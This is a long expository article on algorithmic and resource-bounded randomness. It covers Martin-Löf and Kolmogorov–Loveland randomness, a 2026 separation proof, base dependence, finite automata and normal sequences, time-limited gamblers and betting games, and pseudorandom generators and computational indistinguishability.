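The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Kolmogorov conjectured that for some Kolmogorov–Loveland stochastic sequences, the complexity of the first n entries grows only like the logarithm of n. The first million entries would then have a complexity of roughly 20 bits, up to a constant factor and an added constant. Andrei Muchnik refuted the conjecture by showing that every Kolmogorov–Loveland stochastic sequence has infinitely many initial segments that are almost incompressible.

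Merkle and colleagues strengthened "infinitely many" to "all but finitely many". If C(n) is the complexity of the first n entries of a Kolmogorov–Loveland stochastic sequence, then C(n)/n approaches 1, so only finitely many initial segments can have a program 1% shorter than themselves. Reading in order guarantees much less. On some sequences, no computable gambler who bets in order can win without limit, even though every initial segment compresses to about a third of its length. These sequences are also Church stochastic, because a computable gambler could win without limit by exploiting any bias that a total computable rule could find.

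The saving can still grow without limit as long as its share of the length shrinks to zero. A code that exploits the coin's fading bias would save about 140 of the first 10,000 bits, or 1.4%, and a smaller share later.

Lists of uncomputed facts, which already failed Church's test, also fall far short here. For the list recording whether each digit of pi is a 7, a fixed program can produce the first n entries given only n, so the complexity of those entries grows only like the logarithm of n.

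### Martin-Löf's tests

Coin tosses have regularities other than their frequencies. In 1966 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf gave a definition of randomness that covers all the regularities a program can check. A Martin-Löf test consists of sets of sequences U1, U2, U3 and so on. For each m, a program lists finite conditions on the entries, and Um contains every sequence that meets at least one of them. The probability that fair coin tosses produce a sequence in Um must be at most 2^−m. A sequence fails the test if it lies in every Um, and it is **Martin-Löf random** if it fails no test.

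For example, let Um contain the sequences whose first m even-numbered entries are all zeros. Fair tosses produce such a sequence with probability exactly 2^−m, and a sequence fails the test if all its even-numbered entries are zeros. Martin-Löf proved that there is a single test that every sequence failing any test also fails. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) describes the result as the existence of a largest "effectively null" set, which contains every non-random sequence.

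Martin-Löf randomness has the stability that Kolmogorov–Loveland stochasticity lacks. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves that if a total computable rule reads a Martin-Löf random sequence in order and picks infinitely many entries, those entries also form a Martin-Löf random sequence.

The German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr objected that the definition was too strict. The program behind a test may list a condition at any time, so a failure will eventually show up, but there may be no way to tell beforehand how long that will take. Schnorr wanted a sequence to count as non-random only if someone could make money betting on it with a computable strategy. This is a reasonable demand for anyone who sells tickets, because a regularity that customers can recognise only after all the bets are settled costs the seller nothing.

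### Betting out of order

Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness lets Schnorr's gambler bet on the entries of a sequence in any order. At each step the gambler chooses an unread position and the fraction of current capital to stake on its value. The stake may be zero, so the gambler can read later entries without risk and then bet on earlier ones. A sequence is **Kolmogorov–Loveland random** if no computable strategy of this kind makes the gambler's capital grow without bound.

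Variable stakes can sometimes replace the freedom to choose the order. In the sequence of keys and hints, an in-order gambler sees the key at stage 10 and then stakes 10% of current capital on each of the next 4,000 entries, always betting that the entry matches the key. This typically multiplies the capital by about 500 million. More generally, Merkle and colleagues show that if a computable strategy eventually reads every position on every sequence, some in-order strategy wins on every sequence where the first one wins. Choosing the order therefore helps a gambler only if the strategy can leave some positions permanently unread.

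Reading in any order also prevents gamblers from pooling their strategies. An in-order gambler can divide a dollar among several accounts, as in Ville's theory, and do nearly as well as the best of them. Two out-of-order gamblers may want to read the same entries in different orders, and once one has turned over an entry, the other can no longer bet on it. Merkle and colleagues illustrate this with lists of statements, such as "program number n eventually stops", whose true statements, recorded as ones, can be found one by one by a program. They describe two strategies, at least one of which wins on any such list. The first reads in order and always stakes two-thirds of its capital on a zero, which works if ones are rare enough. The second searches for entries it can confirm are ones and bets on each as it finds it. Yet no single strategy wins on all these lists, because someone who knows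 the strategy can build a list on which it loses every bet.

Every Martin-Löf random sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets on fair coin tosses will ever hold more than 2^m dollars with probability at most 2^−m, so the sequences on which this happens form the set Um of a test. Muchnik, Semenov and Vladimir Uspensky asked in 1998 whether the converse also holds. If it did, Schnorr's objection would be much weaker, because some computable gambler could win unlimited money on any sequence that fails a Martin-Löf test.

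Merkle and colleagues found in 2005 that the two notions are at least close. If a sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random, then either its even-numbered entries or its odd-numbered entries form a Martin-Löf random sequence, and the same holds for any other computable way of splitting it into two infinite parts. Suppose instead that both halves fail a test. One gambler reads the even half, without betting, until the test's program lists a condition that the entries meet. The time this takes is the deadline. The gambler collects every condition that the other half's test has produced by then, and bets that the odd half meets one of them. A random sequence would be unlikely to meet any of these conditions, so the bet pays well if it succeeds. A second gambler does the same with the halves exchanged. Infinitely often, the deadline set by one half is at least as late as the one set by the other,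 so at least one of the gamblers keeps winning.

Petrović (2026), in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?*, found rules that always pick a Martin-Löf random sequence from a Kolmogorov–Loveland random one. The rules move forward through the sequence, and different values read earlier always lead them to different positions.

### The separation of November 2026

Liu and Meng settled the question on 23 November 2026 in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, which proved that Martin-Löf randomness is strictly stronger. Some sequences fail a Martin-Löf test even though no computable gambler can win without limit by betting on their terms, in any order. Liu and Meng used OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra to help construct the sequences and develop the proof.

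Their idea starts with three entries that are fair coin tosses, except that the number of ones among them is always even. Any two of them look fair, but together they determine the third. If the first two are 1 and 0, the third must be 1. A gambler who knows which three entries belong together can read two without betting, then double the capital by betting all of it on the last. A test has an easier task, because it can check the connection after all three entries are known, while the gambler has to know it before reading the last one.

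Liu and Meng impose large systems of such parity equations on infinitely many separate blocks of entries. Fair tosses satisfy r independent equations with probability 2^−r. Each system is the output of a program much shorter than r bits. Suppose one program has 1,000 bits and produces 2,100 equations. There are 2^1000 programs of that length, so the probability that fair tosses satisfy any system of at least 2,100 equations from one of these programs is at most 2^1000 × 2^−2100 = 2^−1100. The test can therefore include all these systems without knowing which one was imposed. It runs every program in parallel and adds a system whenever a program stops and produces one, however long that takes.

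The gambler can run the same programs but does not know how long to wait for them, and the blocks lie where betting in the meantime is useless. To arrange this, Liu and Meng first limit the gamblers' stakes so that the squares of the staked fractions never add up to more than 1/2. Any winning strategy can cut its stakes to meet this limit and still win. For each block, they then choose a large pool of positions. With high probability, a given gambler who sees fair answers will either read the whole pool or leave at least a fixed fraction of it unread.

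For a system of r equations, the pool has r^8 positions, the block has r², and there are r^24 candidates for the block and its equations. With r = 1,000, the block is a million positions in a pool of 10^24, and any one position belongs to at most 2 in 10^18 of the candidates. If a gambler reads the whole pool, the fractions staked on the block add up to less than two millionths on average over the candidates. If a gambler leaves a fixed fraction of the pool unread, then for most candidates so many entries of the block stay unread that the equations never determine any of them. Yet identifying one candidate takes only about 240 bits, and for large enough r the program's length in bits stays far below the number of equations. Liu and Meng choose each successive block to work against more gamblers, and keep the expected gains small enough that their total over all blocks is finite.

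Four days later, Kjos-Hanssen's *Base Dependence and Lowness for Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness* (2026) reported that the theorem had been verified in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. According to the paper, the gambler lacks a deadline. For any function g that no computable function bounds from some point on, Kjos-Hanssen builds a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence in which the program for each system of r equations stops within g(r) steps. A gambler who can look up the values of g knows when to stop waiting, and wins on this sequence even when reading in order.

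Schnorr's objection therefore still holds. A sequence can have a regularity that a program will eventually confirm but that no computable gambler can use to win unlimited money. The gambler's standard seems better for pricing tickets, since the seller can lose money only through bets.

### Random in base 4 but not in base 2

But the gambler's standard also has a weakness, because whether a number meets it can depend on the base in which the number is written. Kjos-Hanssen proved that a real number's expansion can be Kolmogorov–Loveland random in base 4 but not in base 2.

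The two expansions contain the same information. Each base-4 digit stands for two binary digits, so 0.011011... in binary becomes 0.123... in base 4. A gambler who bets on the binary digits can read the first digit of every pair far ahead and leave the second digits unread, whereas one who bets on the base-4 digits always sees both digits of a pair at once.

Kjos-Hanssen uses this difference by placing Liu and Meng's equations alternately among the even-numbered and the odd-numbered binary digits, so that both halves of the binary expansion fail a Martin-Löf test. By the splitting theorem of Merkle and colleagues, the binary expansion cannot be Kolmogorov–Loveland random, and one of the two gamblers who use one half as a deadline for the other will win. These gamblers have no counterpart in base 4, because anyone who reads ahead in one half also sees the matching digits in the other. Conversely,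 a number that is random in base 2 is always random in base 4, since a binary gambler can read the digits in pairs.

Claude Fable 5.2 and ChatGPT 6 Pro sketched the proofs of the main result, and ChatGPT formalised them in Lean.

Two people could sell tickets on the digits of such a number to customers with the same computing power. If one sells tickets on the base-4 digits at a quarter of the prize, no customer with a computable strategy can win without limit. If the other sells tickets on the binary digits at half the prize, some customer can. The first seller could even take bets on half a digit, such as whether it is one of 0 and 1 or one of 2 and 3, as long as the customer then sees the whole digit. The only difference is that the first seller reveals two binary digits at a time and the second reveals one.

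A bounded reasoner who applies a standard of this kind to mathematical facts must therefore choose how to write them, as well as choosing a list and its order. The verdict can change even when a trivial calculation turns one version into the other. Martin-Löf randomness, by contrast, does not depend on the base, and neither does the kind defined by computable gamblers who bet in order.

The sequences that separate these notions are also very unlike the digits of pi, because no program can compute them. Computing the example for which Kjos-Hanssen gives an explicit bound would need a machine with answers to a halting problem five levels up, where each level concerns machines that have the answers to the level below. It is also unclear how far the dependence on the base extends. For bases such as 2 and 3, where neither base's digits split neatly into the other's, Kjos-Hanssen conjectures but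 has not proved that a number can be random in either base without being random in the other. Binary and decimal digits do not split neatly into each other either.

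## From 1968: rules with limited memory and time

The digits of pi can pass a standard only if its rules are too weak to compute them. In 1968 the Soviet mathematician V. N. Agafonov worked out exactly which sequences pass when the rules have a fixed amount of memory.

### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a sequence one digit at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the digit it reads. If some states are labeled "pick", the automaton is a selection rule that picks the next digit whenever it is in one of those states.

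An automaton with only two states can apply the rule "pick the next digit if the number of sevens so far is odd". It switches state at every 7 and otherwise stays in the same state. The rules of Reichenbach and Popper could not do this because they depend only on the last few entries, whereas a single 7 in the distant past still affects which digits the automaton picks.

A decimal sequence is normal if every block of k digits has limiting frequency 1/10^k. Agafonov proved that a sequence is normal exactly when, for every automaton that selects infinitely many of its digits, each digit makes up a tenth of the selection. An automaton's longer memory is therefore no help, because if its selection is biased, some block of digits in the sequence already has the wrong frequency.

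Bienvenu, Gimbert and Pulari (2025) note in *The Agafonov and Schnorr-Stimm Theorems for Probabilistic Automata* that Champernowne's sequence, 123456789101112..., is normal, while pi is only conjectured to be. The two-state automaton starts picking after the first 7, and its first 18 picks are 8, 9 and the digits of the numbers from 10 to 17. Nine of these picks are ones, but by Agafonov's theorem the share of ones among all its picks falls to a tenth in the long run.

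A program can predict every digit of the same sequence by keeping the current number in memory, writing it out and adding one. An automaton cannot do this indefinitely because the numbers outgrow any fixed memory. An automaton with 5,888,889 states, one for each digit of the numbers up to 999,999, could predict all of those digits, but after that it would do no better than chance in the long run. So one-tenth is a reasonable probability for a reasoner with the automaton's memory to give each possible next digit, but not for anybody who can count.

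Schnorr and Stimm proved the matching theorem for gamblers in 1972. Each state of the automaton now carries a fixed bet, and a sequence is normal exactly when no such gambler can win without limit. Suppose a sequence is not normal because a 7 follows a 3 in 20% of cases, while the other nine digits share the remaining 80% equally. A gambler who remembers whether the last digit was a 3 can spread all the capital over the ten digits in those proportions. At fair odds, a 7 doubles the capital and any other digit leaves eight-ninths of it. After 1,000 bets with 200 sevens, the capital has grown by a factor of 2^200 × (8/9)^800, or about 2 × 10^19.

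The two standards agree for finite automata, even though Ville had shown that gamblers can beat some sequences whose frequencies no selection rule can change. The proof by Bienvenu and colleagues shows why. An automaton has finitely many states and stakes a fixed fraction of its capital in each. On a normal sequence, the digits it meets in any one state have the right frequencies, so it loses capital if it keeps staking the same fraction, as a gambler would on a Church stochastic sequence. The gambler who beat Ville's sequence staked ever smaller fractions, which an automaton cannot do because it has only finitely many different bets.

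### What n measures

People and computers can count, so a standard for them has to limit time as well as memory. A selection rule runs in time t(n) if, after reading the first n entries in order, it decides within t(n) steps whether to pick the next entry. A sequence is **t(n)-stochastic** with frequency p if 1s have limiting frequency p in every infinite subsequence that such a rule picks.

Here n is the number of entries already read, so the limit becomes very loose for later entries. If t(n) = n³, a rule may spend about 10^300 steps on the 10^100th digit of pi. A simple method computes the first n digits of pi in roughly n² steps, so the rule can compute the digits and pick out the sevens. The list of sevens in pi is therefore not n³-stochastic.

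MacFie's convention measures time by the length of the question instead. In binary, 10^100 is 333 bits long, so a cubic time limit allows about 37 million steps. No known method finds the digit in that many steps, but a rule with so little time cannot read the earlier entries either.

Complexity theorists usually attach each entry to a string of zeros and ones, and list the strings in order of length. The entry records whether some statement about the string is true, for instance that it is a prime number in binary. A rule's running time can then be measured against the number of entries or the length of the string. *A Generalization of Resource-Bounded Measure* (Buhrman, van Melkebeek and colleagues, 2000) gives the conversion. If N entries cover the strings up to length n, then N is about 2^n, so a running time polynomial in the number of entries, N^c, is exponential in the length of the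 string, 2^(cn). A "polynomial-time" gambler in this literature is generally allowed time polynomial in the number of entries. Someone who wants to justify a probability for a remote digit needs to know which measure a theorem uses.

*Sub-computable Bounded Randomness*, by Buss, Cenzer and Remmel, describes an early test devised by Wilber. A program must guess the entry for each string from the string alone, in time polynomial in the string's length. A list passes if every such program's share of correct guesses tends to one half. Wilber constructed a list that passes and that a program can compute in exponential time. The guessing program is in a position close to that of someone buying a ticket on a remote digit, who has a short question and no table of earlier answers.

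But the test can miss a bias on a thin sub-list. Among the first million positions, only about one in a thousand is a perfect square, and the share shrinks toward zero further along the list. A program could answer correctly at every square position and still be right only half the time overall. A selection rule that picks only the squares would reveal the bias. *On the notion of infinite pseudorandom sequences*, by Ko, adapted von Mises's collectives themselves to polynomial time.

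### Defeating every rule of a given speed

For every reasonable t, some computable sequence is t(n)-stochastic. "Reasonable" means that a program can compute t(n) in about t(n) steps, so it can detect when a rule has used up its time. The proof treats the rules as betting strategies, pools their money, and chooses each entry so that the pool never grows.

Such a choice always exists. The pool after the string w is the average of the pools after w0 and w1, so at least one of those two is no larger than the pool after w. If the pool would grow after a one, the next entry is a zero. Otherwise, the next entry is a one.

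Suppose, for example, that rule A picks every entry, rule B picks the entries in even positions, and rule C picks any entry that comes straight after a one. Each rule gets two gamblers, who start with $1 each. Whenever the rule picks an entry, one gambler stakes half of their capital on a one and the other stakes half of theirs on a zero.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
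| Picked by | A | A, B, C | A | A, B, C | A, C | A, B | A | A, B, C |
| Net bet | none | $0.50 on 1 | none | $0.63 on 0 | $0.75 on 1 | $0.28 on 1 | none | $0.54 on 0 |
| Entry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool afterwards | $6.00 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $4.88 | $4.13 | $3.84 | $3.84 | $3.30 |

At position 4, for example, rule A has already picked 1, 0, 1, so its gambler on ones has 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 = $1.125 and its gambler on zeros has $0.375. Rules B and C have each picked only the 0 at position 2, so their gamblers on zeros have $1.50 each and their gamblers on ones have $0.50 each. Every gambler bets half its money, which puts $1.0625 on a one and $1.6875 on a zero. The entry is a one because less money is bet on it, and the pool loses the difference of $0.625.

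The sequence repeats 1, 1, 0, 0 forever from position 3, and the entries picked by each of the three rules show no bias in the long run. A fourth rule, "pick an entry if the one two places before it was a 0", would pick only ones. If the pool also included gamblers using that rule, the sequence would have to break this pattern.

Stakes of one half are also too large. A gambler who uses them makes money only by winning more than about 63% of the bets, so a rule could select 60% ones without making any gambler rich. The full construction gives each rule more gamblers, who stake a quarter, an eighth and so on. If the share of ones that a rule selects kept returning to 51%, or to any other fixed level above a half, the winnings of one of these gamblers would grow without limit, and so would the pool. This cannot happen, because the pool never exceeds its starting value.

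The remaining step is to pool infinitely many rules, which is difficult because no program can tell in general which programs always stay within their time limit. *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems* (Nandakumar, S and Tiwari, 2026) describes a method due to Ambos-Spies, Neis and Terwijn. The method lists all programs and gives program number i a share of 1/2^i. Program i starts betting only at entry 2^i, and if it ever exceeds its time limit or makes an unfair bet, the method freezes its capital at that point. The pooled gambler then needs only about t(n) · n · log n steps. Turning rules into gamblers and building the sequence from its first entry add further factors of about n.

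The sequence is therefore computable, and not much harder to compute than the rules are to run. The argument that ruled out computable sequences under Church's definition does not apply, because a rule that computed the next entry would take longer than t(n). The proof uses no unproved assumption. Cryptographers have a harder task because their generators must run faster than the tests they withstand, whereas this sequence may take longer to compute than any of the rules is allowed to run.

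But the guarantee is weak in practice. More than a thousand programs have ten bits or fewer, so some of them start betting only after entry 2^1000, or about 10^301. Until then, the construction does not stop them from finding a bias. Another schedule could include them sooner, but the sequence would take longer to compute.

The same method works for tickets that cost a tenth of the prize, because the fair-bet equation for that price also makes the current pool an average of the two possible next ones. In *Equivalence of Measures of Complexity Classes*, Breutzmann and Lutz developed the theory of polynomial-time gamblers for such prices, including prices that vary from entry to entry. Suppose two lists of prices can be computed in polynomial time and both stay bounded away from 0 and 1. Breutzmann and Lutz showed that if the differences between the lists add up to a finite total, gamblers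 can win without limit at one list exactly when they can at the other. So if a seller's price for the nth ticket were off by 1/n², the errors would be harmless.

A sequence that defeats these gamblers can still contain a lot of information. Nandakumar and colleagues build one in stages, letting the pool grow by a factor of at most 1 + 1/i² at stage i. At least one in every i² + 1 possible continuations meets this limit. Stage i adds i + log₂(i² + 1) entries, rounded up, which leaves at least 2^i allowed continuations, enough to encode any i bits. At stage 100, for example, 114 entries carry 100 bits of a message. The growth factors for all the stages multiply to less than 3.7, so no gambler in the pool wins without limit. A program with slightly more than polynomial time could read out the message, which could be a whole encyclopedia.

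Such sequences are also common. Ambos-Spies, Terwijn and Zheng (1994), in *Resource bounded randomness and weakly complete problems*, showed that for any fixed c, the sequences that defeat all n^c-time gamblers have "p-measure 1", meaning that a single polynomial-time gambler wins without limit on all the others. In this sense, almost every sequence that an exponential-time program can compute defeats all n^c-time gamblers. This gives some support for assigning probabilities to a sequence that nobody knows how to predict, but it proves nothing about any particular sequence, and the sequences that people ask about are hardly a random sample.

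### How much a time-limited gambler can add

Ambos-Spies, Mayordomo and colleagues (1996), in *Resource-bounded balanced genericity, stochasticity and weak randomness*, proved that t(n)-stochasticity is equivalent to balanced genericity, a notion from a different part of complexity theory. Consider a t(n)-time procedure that sometimes names a value for the next entry, such as "the same as the last one". A sequence is t(n)-generic if, whenever such a procedure names values infinitely often, the sequence takes a named value at least once. Complexity theorists use generic sequences because they avoid every simple pattern of this sort. But a generic sequence may take the named value very rarely, so someone could profit by betting against that value. Balanced genericity controls how often the sequence takes it.

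They also described t(n)-stochastic sequences in terms of betting, as those on which no "simple" t(n)-time gambler can win. A simple gambler is roughly one who always stakes the same fraction of capital. This fits the explanation for automata, which can choose from only finitely many fractions. Gamblers who can vary their stakes freely are strictly stronger, so Ville's objection still applies under a time limit.

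The gap matters to a seller because stochasticity doesn't require frequencies to settle down at any particular speed. Wang, in *Randomness and Complexity*, studied sequences that no polynomial-time gambler can beat, even with stakes of any size, and proved that they obey the law of the iterated logarithm, as coin tosses do. The lead of ones over zeros after n entries keeps coming close to √(2n ln ln n), but for any fixed percentage, such as 1%, there is a point after which the lead never exceeds this value by that much. At a million entries the formula gives about 2,300. The earlier coin with a fading bias produces stochastic sequences in which ones lead by about 42,000 after a million tosses.

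Schnorr's complaint about gains that nobody can recognise in time suggests a further restriction. Buss and colleagues consider gamblers who must commit to a timetable: for every n, they must have a capital of at least 2^n by the deadline f(n), where f belongs to the same limited class of functions as the strategy. This restriction is too strict, because Buss and colleagues construct a computable sequence that defeats every primitive recursive gambler with such a timetable but is not stochastic. A gambler who misses one deadline is out for good, so one can build a sequence that makes the first gambler miss a deadline, adds an enormous run of ones, and then does the same to the next gambler. A seller would lose heavily on the runs of ones, even though the customers had missed their deadlines.

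### Betting games

All these gamblers read in order. Buhrman and colleagues defined betting games, in which a gambler has a time limit but may ask about the strings in any order, as in Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness. A game runs in time t(n) if all questions about strings of length n come within the first t(n) steps of play.

The deadline makes any single gambler easy to defeat. To decide the entry for a string x of length n, a program simulates the game for t(n) steps and answers every question so that the gambler loses, or with "false" if the gambler bets nothing. If the gambler asks about x, that answer is the entry. If the steps run out first, the entry is "false", which cannot affect the gambler's capital because the gambler may no longer ask about x. The program computes this list in time t(n), and the gambler never has more than the starting capital when playing on it.

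Defeating all such gamblers at once is harder because they cannot pool their money when they read in different orders. Buhrman and colleagues therefore convert each betting game into a gambler that reads the entries in order. After reading some entries, this gambler computes the average capital the original would have if fair coin tosses supplied the rest. These averages form a martingale that, after a small adjustment to the betting game, wins wherever the game wins. The martingales can be pooled, so a computable sequence can defeat all t(n)-time betting games too, again without any unproved assumption. But each average may cover 2^t(n) possible courses of play, so computing this sequence may take exponentially longer than playing the games.

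A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks like coin tosses. It would provide a shortcut, because one could average over the seeds instead. E denotes time 2^(cn) and EXP denotes time 2^(n^c), for any constant c. Buhrman and colleagues prove that if a generator computable in E with seeds of length n is secure against every circuit of size up to 2^(an), for some a > 0, then every betting game in E has an in-order gambler in E that wins on every list where the game wins. For EXP, security against circuits of size 2^(n^a) is enough.

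Without that assumption, reading out of order may be an advantage. Buhrman and colleagues give an example with lists in which a polynomial-time program can find the entry for any string x by looking up the entries for other strings, some of them perhaps longer than x. A gambler who can read out of order looks up those entries without betting, then bets everything on the entry for x. The gambler does not know which program works for a given list, so he divides his capital among all of them. The share that follows the right program doubles at every bet and grows a millionfold after 20 bets. A gambler who must read in order reaches x before the longer strings and cannot look up their entries first.

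These lists include all the hardest problems in EXP, those to which every other problem in EXP reduces. The example is therefore connected with an old question about BPP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program with access to coin tosses can solve with a small chance of error. In 2000 nobody had proved that BPP differs from EXP, though most complexity theorists strongly believed it. Buhrman and colleagues showed that any one of the following would prove it:

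- an in-order EXP gambler who wins on all the hardest problems in EXP;
- a proof that whenever two betting games win on two sets of lists, a single betting game wins on both sets;
- a proof that easy rearrangements of the strings never help or harm in-order gamblers.

If BPP and EXP were equal, the order of reading would matter even for lists of computable facts. Under that assumption, *Closure of resource-bounded randomness notions under polynomial time permutations* (2017) gives a sequence that no polynomial-time gambler can beat until someone rearranges it. Some of its entries are answers to hard questions, and the rest behave like coin tosses. The rearrangement puts enough coin tosses before each answer for a gambler to read them without betting and feed them to a randomised algorithm, which finds the nth answer with an error probability of at most 2^−n. At n = 20, that is less than one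 in a million.

### Rules that toss coins

That gambler finds coin tosses inside the sequence, but any gambler could bring a coin. The coin has no connection with the sequence, so it seems that it should not help, and for automata it does not. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that on a normal sequence, an automaton that moves between states at random will, with probability one, still find the right frequencies and will not win an unlimited amount.

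Coin flips can help a program with no time limit predict a sequence. Bienvenu and colleagues report an earlier construction, from 2022, of a sequence that no program without coin flips can predict, by selection or by betting, but that a program with coin flips can.

An averaging argument rules this out if the coin-tossing gambler reaches a decision at every step with probability one. A gambler who tosses three coins is following one of eight strategies, and a gambler without coins can divide the capital equally among the eight. The same method works for any number of coins, with more strategies. But if some results of the tosses make the program run forever, the gambler without coins may never learn how much of the capital to stake. The gambler in the 2022 construction must therefore use a program that can run forever.

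A time limit removes that possibility, since a rule that has not decided in time counts as having skipped the entry. Coins can then save only time. *Probabilistic Martingales and BPTIME Classes* (Regan and Sivakumar, 1998) shows that in-order gamblers who estimate their capital by random sampling can simulate betting games, so the time saved can make up for having to read in order. A gambler without coins can instead average over every possible result of the tosses. A t(n)-time rule tosses at most n · t(n) coins over its first n decisions if t never decreases, so the averaging takes roughly 2^(n · t(n)) steps. A sequence that defeats every in-order gambler running in about that time therefore also defeats every t(n)-time rule with coins, and the pooling construction can produce such a sequence.

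## From 1982: computational indistinguishability compared with stochasticity

Cryptographers need a fast program whose output looks like coin tosses even to people with far more computing time than the program uses. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, Manuel Blum and Micali, and Andrew Yao published papers that together made "looks like" precise. Under their standard, a tester tries to tell two sources of strings apart and may use any difference between them, whereas a selection rule can only detect a shift in frequency.

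### Telling two sources apart

Suppose a machine produces strings of k bits, and a tester has to decide whether a given string came from the machine or from k tosses of a fair coin. A test is a program that reads the string and either accepts or rejects it, and it may toss coins of its own. If X_k and Y_k are two sources of strings of length k, the advantage of a test A is

|Pr[A accepts a string from X_k] − Pr[A accepts a string from Y_k]|.

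For example, if 60% of the machine's strings begin with a 1, the test "accept if the first bit is a 1" distinguishes them from fair coin flips with advantage 0.1.

Goldwasser, in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, calls two families of sources **computationally indistinguishable** if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage, meaning that for every power c the advantage is below 1/k^c at all large enough lengths k. An advantage of 2^−k is negligible, but 1/k³ is not, because a tester could make the difference obvious by collecting about k^6 strings, which is polynomially many. A source is **pseudorandom** if it is computationally indistinguishable from fair coin tosses. Goldwasser notes that the same definition works with other limits on the tester, such as on its memory.

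Some sources pass as fair coins simply because they are almost identical to them. Goldwasser describes one that matches fair coins except that the string of all zeros turns up half as often as it should, and the string of all ones one and a half times as often. At 100 bits, each of these strings has a chance of about one in 10^30, so nobody would notice the difference, however much computing power they had. The interesting sources differ greatly from fair coins, and pass only because the tester has too little time to detect the difference.

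Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, give a game in which this kind of hiding protects a fixed fact. Player 1 seals one of two options in an envelope, player 2 guesses which one it is, and player 1 opens the envelope. The winner gains one unit and the loser loses one. Each player does best to choose at random, with equal chances. Instead of using an envelope, player 1 can encrypt the choice with a random key, send the encrypted message, and reveal the key after the guess. Only one choice is consistent with the message, so someone with unlimited time could work it out, but for player 2 it is an uncomputed fact.

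Messages that hide one option are computationally indistinguishable from messages that hide the other. Halpern and colleagues prove that the players can therefore go on choosing at random as if they had an envelope, and that no polynomial-time player can gain more than a negligible amount by doing anything else.

The probability of one half comes from player 1's random choice. If player 2 knew that player 1 nearly always picks the first option, the encrypted message would give no reason to think otherwise. Indistinguishability therefore allows a bounded reasoner to carry a probability over from a case where it is already known to a case where the answer is fixed but out of reach. Stochasticity has to get the number from the list itself, as a limiting frequency. (Outcome indistinguishability, a later notion, applies the cryptographers' comparison to forecasts.)

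### Generators and the next bit

A **pseudorandom generator** must run in polynomial time and turn random k-bit seeds into longer, pseudorandom strings. Its outputs are distributed very differently from coin tosses, since a generator that stretches 1,000 bits into 2,000 can produce at most 2^1000 of the 2^2000 possible strings.

Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub designed a simple one. It squares a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder on division by n, and outputs the last binary digit of each remainder. Here n is the product of two primes that both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. With n = 11 × 19 = 209 and a starting number of 3, the remainders are 9, 81, 82, 36, 42, 92, 104, 157, 196, 169, 137 and 168, and then 9 again. The output is

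1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0

repeated for ever. If n has 600 digits, the cycle is normally far too long for anyone to reach its end. The number n is public and the starting number is the secret seed. Goldwasser credits Michael Rabin with the proof that undoing the squaring is as hard as factoring n, and later proofs extended this to telling the output from coin tosses.

Blum and Micali required that nobody who has seen the first i − 1 bits be able to guess bit i with a probability noticeably above one half. A seller of tickets on successive bits needs exactly this. Yao's work showed that this requirement, which seems weaker than passing every test, is equivalent to it.

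Turning a predictor into a test is easy. If a program correctly guesses bit i of a generator's output with probability 1/2 + ε, the test runs that program on the earlier bits and accepts if the guess is right. Fair coin flips pass with probability 1/2, and the generator's output passes with probability 1/2 + ε.

Turning a test into a predictor takes more work. Suppose a test accepts m-bit strings from the generator with a probability δ higher than for coin tosses. Make hybrid strings by taking the first i bits from the generator and tossing coins for the rest, and let p_i be the probability that the test accepts such a string. Then p_0 is the probability for coins and p_m is the probability for the generator, so

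(p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + ... + (p_m − p_(m−1)) = δ,

and the average step is δ/m. The predictor sees the first i − 1 bits, tosses coins for bit i and all later bits, and runs the test on the completed string. If the test accepts, the predictor guesses that bit i is what the coin showed. Otherwise it guesses the opposite.

If the coin showed the correct bit, the string is a hybrid with i bits from the generator, and the test accepts it with probability p_i. If the coin showed the wrong bit, the test accepts with probability 2p_(i−1) − p_i, because the average over both cases has to be p_(i−1). The guess is therefore right with probability

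½ · p_i + ½ · (1 − 2p_(i−1) + p_i) = ½ + (p_i − p_(i−1)).

At a randomly chosen position this averages 1/2 + δ/m. Since m is at most polynomial in k, δ/m is non-negligible whenever δ is.

A predictor built from a test may be only slightly better than guessing. If a test accepts 60% of a generator's 1,000-bit strings and 50% of strings of coin tosses, the predictor is right 50.01% of the time. Someone who used it to bet $1 on every bit at even odds would win 20 cents per string on average.

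### Five differences

| | Time-bounded stochasticity | Computational indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | one infinite sequence | a source of many strings |
| Fails if | some rule's picks have a different frequency | some test has a noticeable advantage |
| Finite strings | no guarantee at any length | close to coins from some length on |
| Speed of the source | slower than the rules | usually faster than the tests |
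| Unproved assumptions | none | one-way functions exist |

The digits of pi are a single sequence, and Goldwasser points out that indistinguishability "cannot make sense for a single string". A source that always produces the same string is easily distinguished from coin tosses, because its first bit never varies. Admitting only tests that coin tosses almost always pass would not help, since the tester could have the string built in and reject only that string. A string of 100 coin tosses would pass this test with probability 1 − 2^−100, the fixed string would never pass, and the tester would have to store only 100 bits. Many cryptographic definitions allow a different program for each length, so the tester can do this at every length.

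An infinite sequence escapes this trick, because a selection rule is one finite program and can store only finitely many entries.

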